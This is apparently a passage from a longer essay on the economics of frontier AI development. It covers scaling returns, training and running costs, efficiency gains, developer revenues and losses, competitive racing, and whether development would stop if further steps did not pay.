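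Kapoor and colleagues expect advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. In passages that appear in the newsletter post *KI ist anders*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis explain why by separating the cost of getting and using a technology from the cost of reorganising around it. The first cost has almost disappeared for AI, because a firm needs only an internet connection and a few lines of code, but the second remains. Factories took a generation to rearrange their floors after electric motors replaced the central steam shaft. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff, get regulators' approval and settle who is liable for mistakes.

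Slow adoption and low value both lead to disappointing sales, but they have different implications for the argument's first premise. Low value means that even a firm fully reorganised around AI would gain little from a more intelligent model, while slow adoption means that the firm would gain a lot but has not yet reorganised. The workers in Merali's second experiment are a small example of slow adoption, since the strongest models had already produced better answers than the workers handed in. An employer could capture that improvement by changing who has the final say. Tinder's easy tasks are closer to low value, because no reorganisation would make a smarter model much more useful for them.

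One way to distinguish slow adoption from falling returns to intelligence would be to compare firms that reorganised early with other firms. If the early firms gain more from each new model than the others do, slow adoption is holding back the returns. If the early firms' gains from new models are shrinking too, the returns are falling.

A developer can lose money on a new model in either case, because models go out of date quickly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February of that year. A hospital that takes five years to reorganise around an ability will buy it from whichever company then sells it most cheaply, which may not be the company that paid to develop it. The ability could save the hospital a lot of money and still earn its original developer very little.

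## What each further step costs and whether revenue covers it

A developer with only a year or two to earn back the cost of a model needs to know how fast that cost is growing. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of training a frontier model at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They warned that keeping the same rate of improvement may require ever larger investments. If those investments don't bring in revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and training compute would no longer grow fivefold a year as it has recently. Capability could then stop rising for financial reasons, although better algorithms might still improve it.

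The price of the final training run leaves out most of the computing used to develop a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. At that ratio, a developer whose final run cost $500 million would spend $5 billion on computing in total. Some of the experiments also help later models, so not all of the $5 billion is a cost of this one.

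### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier to illustrate the scaling law, ten times the compute cuts a model's loss by about 11 percent. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for an OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If that exponent applied to these models, ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.81, and 37 times would lower it to 0.76.

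A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token only from 40 to 47 percent. These gains multiply across tokens, so the newer model gives a 100-token passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high as GPT-4 does.

The loss is also an average, which hides where the improvement occurred. Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy to guess. Suppose one token in 100 decides whether the program works, and a new model raises the probability of getting it right from 10 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only 0.022, the same amount that OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year between 2022 and early 2026. Slightly better guesses at comments, which don't affect whether the program works, could lower the loss just as much.

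Post-training further weakens the link between loss and usefulness. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved as the scaling laws predicted. Mowshowitz notes that the later GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5. He also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The scaling law also depends on data growing along with compute. Developers usually split a tenfold increase in compute evenly, using about 3.2 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 3.2 times as much text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about ten trillion tokens of high-quality text and that some training sets are already near that size. Developers can add images and video, or have models write new examples in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the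 answers, but both take extra work that the law does not account for.

### Claims that scaling has hit a wall

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) calculated that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. He expected scores to level off near 95 percent and concluded that scale alone would not lead to human-level AI.

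Shukla's curve was bound to flatten because he chose an S-shaped one and fixed its position using just two models. He also took its exponent for compute, 0.34, from a 2022 study in which that number describes the effect of model size alone. When model size and data grow together, the same study implies an exponent for compute of about 0.15. With an exponent of 0.34, ten times the compute removes 54 percent of the loss above the irreducible error. With 0.15 it removes 29 percent, so the curve should flatten much more slowly than Shukla's does.

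*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that the yearly gain on the older MMLU test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But the two gains removed similar shares of the remaining errors, 29 percent for a rise of 16.1 points from 44 percent and 30 percent for a rise of 3.6 points from 88 percent. The spending figures also come from firms that track investment across the AI industry, so they don't measure the cost of the models tested.

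Gains on any test capped at 100 percent must shrink as scores approach the cap. The table shows one imaginary model's scores on two tests. Each step triples the model's odds of answering correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

| Step | Easier test | Gain in points | Harder test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | | 3.6% | |
| 1 | 75% | 25 | 10% | 6.4 |
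| 2 | 90% | 15 | 25% | 15 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 75% | 25 |

Someone who saw only the easier test would report a wall, and someone who saw only the harder one would report an acceleration.

Scores on newer tests rose steeply in 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026.

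These results show that progress did not stop when MMLU scores levelled off. They are a poor measure of its speed, though, because designers of new tests look for questions that current models get wrong, which leaves a lot of room for scores to rise. FrontierMath's top tier has now run out of room as well, so a plot of its scores will soon make it look as if progress has stopped.

People who predict that progress will stall also tend to assume that methods won't improve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the share of its programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 percent. It projected that a billion dollars would raise the share to 80 percent, and a trillion to only 90. The record was already higher than that when CSET published the estimate, because people had found more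 inventive ways to use existing models.

### What makes a step cheaper

Chips, algorithms and data have all improved. If chips doubled their performance per dollar every two years, a step would take almost seven years to become ten times cheaper. Better algorithms lower the price faster. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By 2026, matching GPT-2's loss took about one seven-hundredth of the compute it had taken in 2019, so efficiency by this measure grew an average of 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how other estimates in their review would affect the price of a step.

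| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Time until a step costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Pretraining, an earlier study | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Whole training process | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| Whole training process, a 2026 study | 10-fold | 1 year |

Under the break-even condition, if g is 3, the wait for the next worthwhile step ranges from six months at the highest of these rates to three years at the lowest. The estimates differ partly because developers have disclosed little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

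Much of the gain in training efficiency seems to come from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public datasets and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design and training methods. Their largest runs were far below frontier scale, where the proportions might differ.

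Some efficiency gains appear only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A developer that stopped buying compute would then also lose part of the benefit of new algorithms.

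Small companies can still find large savings. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. A base model has only been pretrained, so the comparison leaves out the cost of training it to reason and act.

Needing less compute doesn't guarantee lower costs, because the price of compute can rise. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices may be rising, as they would if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. When each chip can do more valuable work, developers bid more for it. If only one developer finds a better algorithm, it saves money, but if all of them find it at once, chip owners may collect part of the saving.

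### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI could lower the cost of a step by doing some of the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues, like Tadepalli, ask when this could become self-sustaining. They calculate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for that to happen. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though they think the figure has been rising.

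Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro a score of about 158.6 in March 2026. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, that difference would roughly double it.

In Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear pile, 9 percent against a threshold of 15 percent corresponds to a k of 0.6, meaning that each neutron produces 0.6 more on average. The reaction dies away without outside neutrons, but each neutron added from outside leads to 2.5 in total (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on). If the feedback stayed that strong, algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast with AI's help as they would from growth in staff and compute alone. Further steps could therefore become cheaper much sooner, even without an intelligence explosion.

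The help may also come in bursts. AI is likely to be most useful where researchers can check results quickly, and some of those areas have limited room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double the program's speed.

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen about seven times as fast as before. Under standard scaling laws, the fall should have slowed, so the speedup could be a sign that AI is helping. But gw's explanation is that OpenAI was catching up on pretraining, in which case AI's help would account for less of the speedup. That explanation fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

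Two indexes of general capability stayed on trend when the loss broke from its own. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article, describes a METR research note on this difference. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a series of output tokens. The loss measures single guesses, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a sudden improvement in guessing may add less to the finished work than the sevenfold figure suggests.

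In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were also improving faster, at about twice their March 2024 to October 2025 pace on well-specified tasks. METR thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. It had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

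In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist compares when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began to improve faster. OpenAI's pace about doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If reinforcement learning had already doubled the pace and AI researchers had then doubled it again, the frontier should be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company sped up only once.

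Epoch AI's index has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, which supports the first part of this argument. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user reads METR's chart as showing a single jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A single new training method or larger model can raise capability a great deal without making the next step cheaper, whereas faster research would lower the cost of every later step.

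In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The index is better evidence than his interview, but both statements could be true if AI's help only kept progress on trend as research got harder, or if the gains came after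 the report.

Using AI for research also costs money. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. The company's own cost is presumably lower, but chips used for research can't serve customers at the same time.

### The cost of running models that reason at length

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Running costs are much higher for models that reason before they answer. At $10 per million output tokens, a direct answer of 500 tokens costs half a cent. Adding 50,000 tokens of reasoning raises that to about 50 cents, and an agent that writes 20 million tokens over a long project costs $200.

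Unlike a recording, which costs nothing to copy, a trained model costs money each time it is used. If a new model can do a job worth $100 but costs $95 to run for that job, the job contributes at most $5 towards the cost of training. If a developer improves its models mainly by having them reason for longer, which raises the cost of each job, its sales may grow without leaving more money for the next model.

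Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running AI agents is rising exponentially along with the length of the tasks they can do, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. If so, some recent progress is in abilities that few customers would find worth buying yet.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of completing a task doubles faster than the length of task that models can complete. Longer tasks should cost more, since people would also charge more for them. According to Bengio and colleagues, task length was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cost per task could triple every year while the cost of replacing an hour of human work fell slightly.

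AI can already do some long tasks cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for compromising the institute's hardest simulated network was $168. Security specialists would almost certainly charge far more for a comparable test of a real network. But hacking is one of AI's strongest areas, and costs may be much higher on work where models need many attempts.

Using long reasoning and tools seems to matter for the recent acceleration. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, so the result doesn't prove that heavy spending on each task caused the acceleration on the other measures.

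High running costs are more likely to delay a use than to rule it out, because the price of any given level of ability has fallen so quickly. Suppose a job costs $10,000 when an AI does it and $1,000 when a person does. If the price of that ability falls by 90 percent a year, the AI will cost the same as the person after one year and a tenth as much after two. The developer has to wait until then for most of its income.

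### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic's accounts show most clearly how these costs compare with income. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. After a profit in the second quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. That fits Todd's suggestion that compute was becoming scarce. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, so it is weak evidence of whether AI is profitable.

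The operating loss was $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue. Operating costs include research and development, so the revenue left after serving and selling current models covered all but that amount of the quarter's research and development.

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its losses. The filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, revenue would take about 13 years to cover them, even if the company spent nothing on anything else. The company can afford them only if revenue keeps growing fast.

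Less has been published about OpenAI's finances. In late 2025 El Louadi, arguing that AI investment was a bubble, put the company's annual losses at $13.5 billion. Bengio and colleagues note that it had announced plans to spend $500 billion on computing infrastructure. In December 2026 Fortune relayed a report that its revenue growth rate was stagnating. Revenue still rises when its growth rate stagnates, but plans of that size become harder to finance.

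The large technology companies pay for much of the equipment. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That totals as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in.

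Capital spending buys equipment that lasts for several years, so its cost can be recovered over that time. If all $740 billion went on equipment that lasts five years, and investors wanted a return of 10 percent a year, the owners would need to earn about $195 billion a year for five years, after paying for electricity and staff. They would need to earn more to cover the next year's spending. By comparison, Anthropic's total revenue was running at $68 billion a year.

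That comparison is too harsh in one respect, since the data centres also run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and the buildings outlast the chips. Adding the technology companies' spending to the AI developers' commitments would also count many chips twice, because when a developer such as Anthropic rents computing from a cloud company, its payments are the cloud company's revenue from those chips.

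### How profitable models can add up to a loss

A company can lose money every year even if each of its models earns back twice its training cost. Suppose a developer trains one model a year and sells it during the following year. Each model costs five times as much to train as the last, in line with the recent growth in compute. Each brings in three times its training cost in sales, and a third of that revenue goes to serving it. The table shows the result in billions of dollars, assuming the developer trains no new model in the fifth year.

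| Year | Sales of last year's model | Cost of serving it | Cost of training the next | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 25 | −15 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 125 | −75 |
| 5 | 375 | 125 | 0 | +250 |

The company loses $94 billion over four years, more each year than the last, but ends up $156 billion ahead. Its losses come entirely from paying for a larger model out of the income from a smaller one. In general, if each model earns m times its training cost after serving costs, and training costs grow by a factor of G each year, a model pays for itself when m is above one, but the company makes a profit in a given year only when m is above G. Here m is 2 and G is 5. If training costs grew by less than a factor of two, the company would become profitable even with m still at 2.

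If the fourth model sold no better than the third, it would bring in $75 billion, cost $25 billion to serve and lose $75 billion overall. The first three models together earned $31 billion more than they cost, so this one failure would leave the company $44 billion in debt. A record of profitable models therefore offers only modest protection, because the next model costs four times as much as all its predecessors combined.

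An annual loss or a small profit at an AI company doesn't show whether added intelligence pays for itself. To find out, an analyst would need each model's lifetime sales, serving costs and development costs, which developers don't publish. Even those figures wouldn't show how much of the sales came from greater intelligence. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but some of that growth would have come from new customers adopting the models it already had. But a developer that kept its old model would probably lose customers as competitors caught up, so the developer's own return on a new model includes the sales it would otherwise have lost.

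Revenue growth gives a rougher test. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. At 47 percent, revenue still grows almost fivefold in a year, close to the rate at which developers have been increasing training compute. At 20 percent a quarter, it would only double, and the company could pay for a fivefold increase in training compute only if compute became much cheaper or investors made up the difference.

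## Whether developers would stop if the next step did not pay

The argument's fourth premise is that developers decide whether to continue only by comparing what a step costs with what it earns them, which is the private return. The social return is the total gain to everyone, including customers and rival companies, minus any harm. Developers may stop while another step would still benefit society if the private return is lower than the social return, or carry on after the benefit has run out if it is higher.

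### Rivals that catch up

A developer earns less than society gains when others can copy its work or catch up before it has recovered its costs. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that diminishing returns to compute will let developers with small budgets approach the performance of the leaders.

They compare a leading developer, whose spending on its newest model grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year as chips improve. Both also get 2.8 times as much out of that computing each year as algorithms improve. A model's loss is

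L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is compute adjusted for better algorithms and 1.7 is the irreducible error. The table shows what the formula implies if both developers start with $1,000.

| Years later | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap in loss between the leader's model and its rival's meek model peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends its rival by more every year. Both losses are approaching 1.7, so the gap can't be larger than the difference between the meek model's loss and 1.7.

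However, the lead in this model keeps growing when measured in time. The meek developer matches the leader's fifth-year model after nearly ten years and its tenth-year model after about nineteen. The leader therefore has more time to sell each successive model before a $1,000 competitor matches it, provided customers still care about the difference. Small differences in loss can matter a lot on long tasks, and Gundlach and colleagues find that leaders keep their advantage longer when a task requires several correct steps.

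The model assumes that developers keep training for the same objective, predicting the next token of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that their result holds for reinforcement learning or for AI models that learn from their own output, because these methods change what an AI model learns as well as how well it learns. They also make an exception for competitive settings, where a tiny edge can decide who wins. These exceptions are large, since reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress. The model also assumes that the meek developer gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does, which trade secrets would prevent.

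The closest real comparison is between closed models and open ones, though the companies that make open models spend far more than $1,000. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between its release and that of the first closed model with the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. These figures show no clear trend, and they may understate the gap because developers of closed models can have stronger ones that they haven't released.

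Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged the leading models by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, so public scores may understate the gap. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the gap "resets every release cycle". Open models are therefore keeping pace a few months behind the leaders, and the lag has not steadily shrunk.

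Followers seem to need less compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much training compute as the open model Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. This fits the idea that money buys only a temporary lead, although followers can also learn from what the leaders have done.

A model may not earn back its cost if its sales last only a few months. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter and found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks. After a year, that share is about 4 percent of what it was. Newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. But the market was growing so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less in dollars. OpenRouter's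 customers can also switch models more easily than most, so revenue elsewhere may last longer.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that an individual model loses 96 percent of its value a year, while the skills, data and methods that its developer carries into the next model lose 40 to 50 percent. A model that loses money may therefore still be worth building for what its developer learns.

They also estimate how the private return compares with the social return. For every $75 million of business that a new model takes from rivals, its buyers gain about $100 million more than they pay. The developer receives the $75 million, which is only a transfer from its rivals, but none of the $100 million. It therefore earns less than society gains, so developers invest too little. This result assumes that the companies' strategies stay fixed and leaves out any harm to people other than the buyers.

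Developers may keep investing even if their lead over open models is short. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A developer can earn enough from a four-month lead to justify the investment if customers will pay a lot for those tasks as soon as a model can do them.

### If investors withdrew

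A developer could also stop because it runs out of money for a step that would have been profitable. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on what investors expect them to earn later, and only partly on current revenue. The budgets would collapse if those expectations did.

The growth rates in "Meek Models" allow a rough estimate of how lower spending would slow progress. While spending grows 3.6-fold a year, compute adjusted for better algorithms grows 14-fold, and a tenfold gain takes about ten months. If spending stayed flat, adjusted compute would grow 3.9-fold a year and the same gain would take 20 months. If budgets fell by 90 percent and stayed there, developers would need 20 months to regain their previous level of adjusted compute.

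The same budgets also pay for research on algorithms, so progress would probably slow more than this. But a collapse would leave data centres that failing companies would have to rent out or sell cheaply. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, internet companies bought fibre-optic cable for a fraction of what it had cost to lay. Buyers with other sources of income, such as governments and large technology companies, could get similar bargains on computing.

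### Why both rivals may invest

Now suppose two developers share a market worth $20 billion, and a better model costs $6 billion to build. A developer that builds one alone takes $18 billion of the sales. If both build one, total sales rise to $22 billion and each developer gets half. The table shows each developer's profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival invests | Rival doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
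| **Developer invests** | Developer 5, rival 5 | Developer 12, rival 2 |
| **Developer doesn't invest** | Developer 2, rival 12 | Developer 10, rival 10 |

Each developer earns more by investing, whatever its rival does, so both invest and make $5 billion each. If neither had invested, each would have made $10 billion. A single company that owned the whole market would build the model only if it cost less than the $2 billion it adds to sales. Two rivals will each build one at any cost up to $8 billion. Between $8 billion and $9 billion, each will invest only if it expects the other to. Above $9 billion neither will, so rivalry delays the point at which developers stop but does not remove it.

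Society can benefit from investment that lowers the companies' profits. The companies in this example lose $10 billion between them by investing, but society still gains overall if customers benefit by more than $10 billion beyond what they pay. Whether the companies invest too much therefore depends on how much customers gain and on whether anyone else is harmed.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models two kinds of harm from AI investment, one through wages and the other through shared risk. Each investor treats both as fixed because its own effect on them is small. When all investors expand together, wages and risk do change, and the social return to AI capacity falls below the private return. Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they count different effects, and nobody has measured which effects are larger.

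In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers three companies racing for a commercial prize when a catastrophe would ruin them all. If each company counts only its own share of the danger, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if a common rule set the pace that maximised their joint payoff.

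In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If a single company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. If all the companies published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace voluntarily. Easy copying would then discourage a dangerous race as well as useful investment.

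These figures illustrate incentives and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model also leaves out income from customers, so it can't show whether companies would keep racing through years of losses.

### Losses that buy a chance, a successor or an advantage

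A step that loses money may still be a good bet if it could lead to something much more valuable. Suppose a step costs $10 billion and brings in $6 billion, but has a 5 percent chance of making possible a further step that would cost $20 billion and bring in $200 billion. Because the developer will learn whether the further step is possible before paying for it, that chance is worth 5 percent of the $180 billion profit, or $9 billion, which more than covers the $4 billion loss on the first step.

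Economists call this option value, because the developer buys the right to continue but doesn't have to use it. But uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. If better algorithms cut the cost of both steps by 60 percent over the next year, the expected profit rises from $5 billion to $11.6 billion. A developer without rivals would wait, but one with a rival should go ahead now if waiting gives the rival more than a 57 percent chance of finishing first and taking all the profit.

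*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence. In its model, competitors don't wait even when the risk of catastrophe is higher, because one that waits may lose its independence to a successful rival or suffer the consequences of the rival's failure. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two models differ on whether restraint can influence a rival. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the rival will accelerate anyway, and that assumption largely determines its conclusion.

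Developers can also use a model to build its successor. If customers will pay only $8 billion for a model that costs $10 billion, the developer loses $2 billion on sales. But if the model's work on research also makes the next step, which would have cost $50 billion, 10 percent cheaper, the developer saves $5 billion and comes out $3 billion ahead. Developers already use AI heavily for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that coding agents' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

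The saving counts only if the next step is worth taking, so it can't justify an endless series of losses. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work customers pay for. A developer would then have steadily cheaper research but little new income.

Governments can fund a step that earns nothing. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion in the 1940s and never had to make a profit. One percent of US GDP is now about $300 billion a year, and a government that feared a rival's weapons might spend on that scale for a modest military lead. Like the traders who paid for a faster cable, it would be buying an advantage over a rival, so it might continue even if the technology brought the country no other benefit, though it would have less reason to do so if it felt secure.

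Some founders also have aims besides profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases may accept losses that an ordinary investor would not. But these aims can also be reasons to stop. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

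Such statements are weak evidence of what a company would do if it were losing money, because they are easy to make. Founders can pursue these aims only while someone funds them. The aims matter most where founders keep control of the company or have backers who share their beliefs.

### Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement

The hope that models will build much better successors would be a poor reason to accept losses if self-improvement soon petered out. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it probably would. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence. What he doubts is that its growth would keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond people, and he gives five reasons:

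- **Burden of proof.** Sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim. A well-known 1960 model of population growth implied an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead.
- **Harder discoveries.** Each billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s.
- **Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
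- **Physical limits.** Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- **Slow returns to computing.** The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad also criticises two philosophers who expect an explosion. David Chalmers argued that a small difference in ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can make a large difference to the machines they design. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nick Bostrom suggested that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but research effort on chips rose 18-fold.

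Progress could still accelerate as discoveries get harder, if better AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this isn't happening yet, which supports Thorstad, but the feedback has been getting stronger. Even the tenfold speed-up in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck would be a very large change if it applied to AI research.

His point about transistors depends on how one measures intelligence. He wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which performance rises exponentially. METR has since published one, the time horizon, but it only partly addresses his point because time horizons grew while developers were rapidly adding compute and staff. This growth shows that AI can improve exponentially with growing investment, but not that it could do so on its own.

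Developers who kept buying more compute could reach superintelligence gradually, without an intelligence explosion, even if each step took more effort than the last. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens one motive for accepting losses, but it doesn't show that development would stop.

### Whether a halt would last

Suppose every developer stopped because the next step would cost a hundred times what it would bring in. If efficiency kept improving 2.5-fold a year, the step would break even after five years. With only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips, it would take almost 14 years. A halt for lack of profit will therefore end when the step becomes cheap enough, unless its cost stops falling or its value falls just as fast.

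The halt might slow the fall in costs. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year because new models enter the market, not because companies cut prices on old ones. If companies stopped releasing models, much of that decline would stop. But universities and small companies could still look for better algorithms, and chips would keep improving as long as people wanted them for other purposes.

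Some costs might not fall at all. If a step adds $10 billion in value but needs $15 billion of laboratory experiments, better algorithms won't make it profitable until someone finds a way to do without the experiments. Saturation could have a similar effect, because a step that adds no value isn't worth taking, however little it costs.

Long halts have happened in other fields. Nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972, although engineers knew how to do it. The United States had won its race with the Soviet Union, and the cost of a landing never fell as fast as the cost of computing has. A halt in AI could last as long if states lost interest and costs stopped falling.

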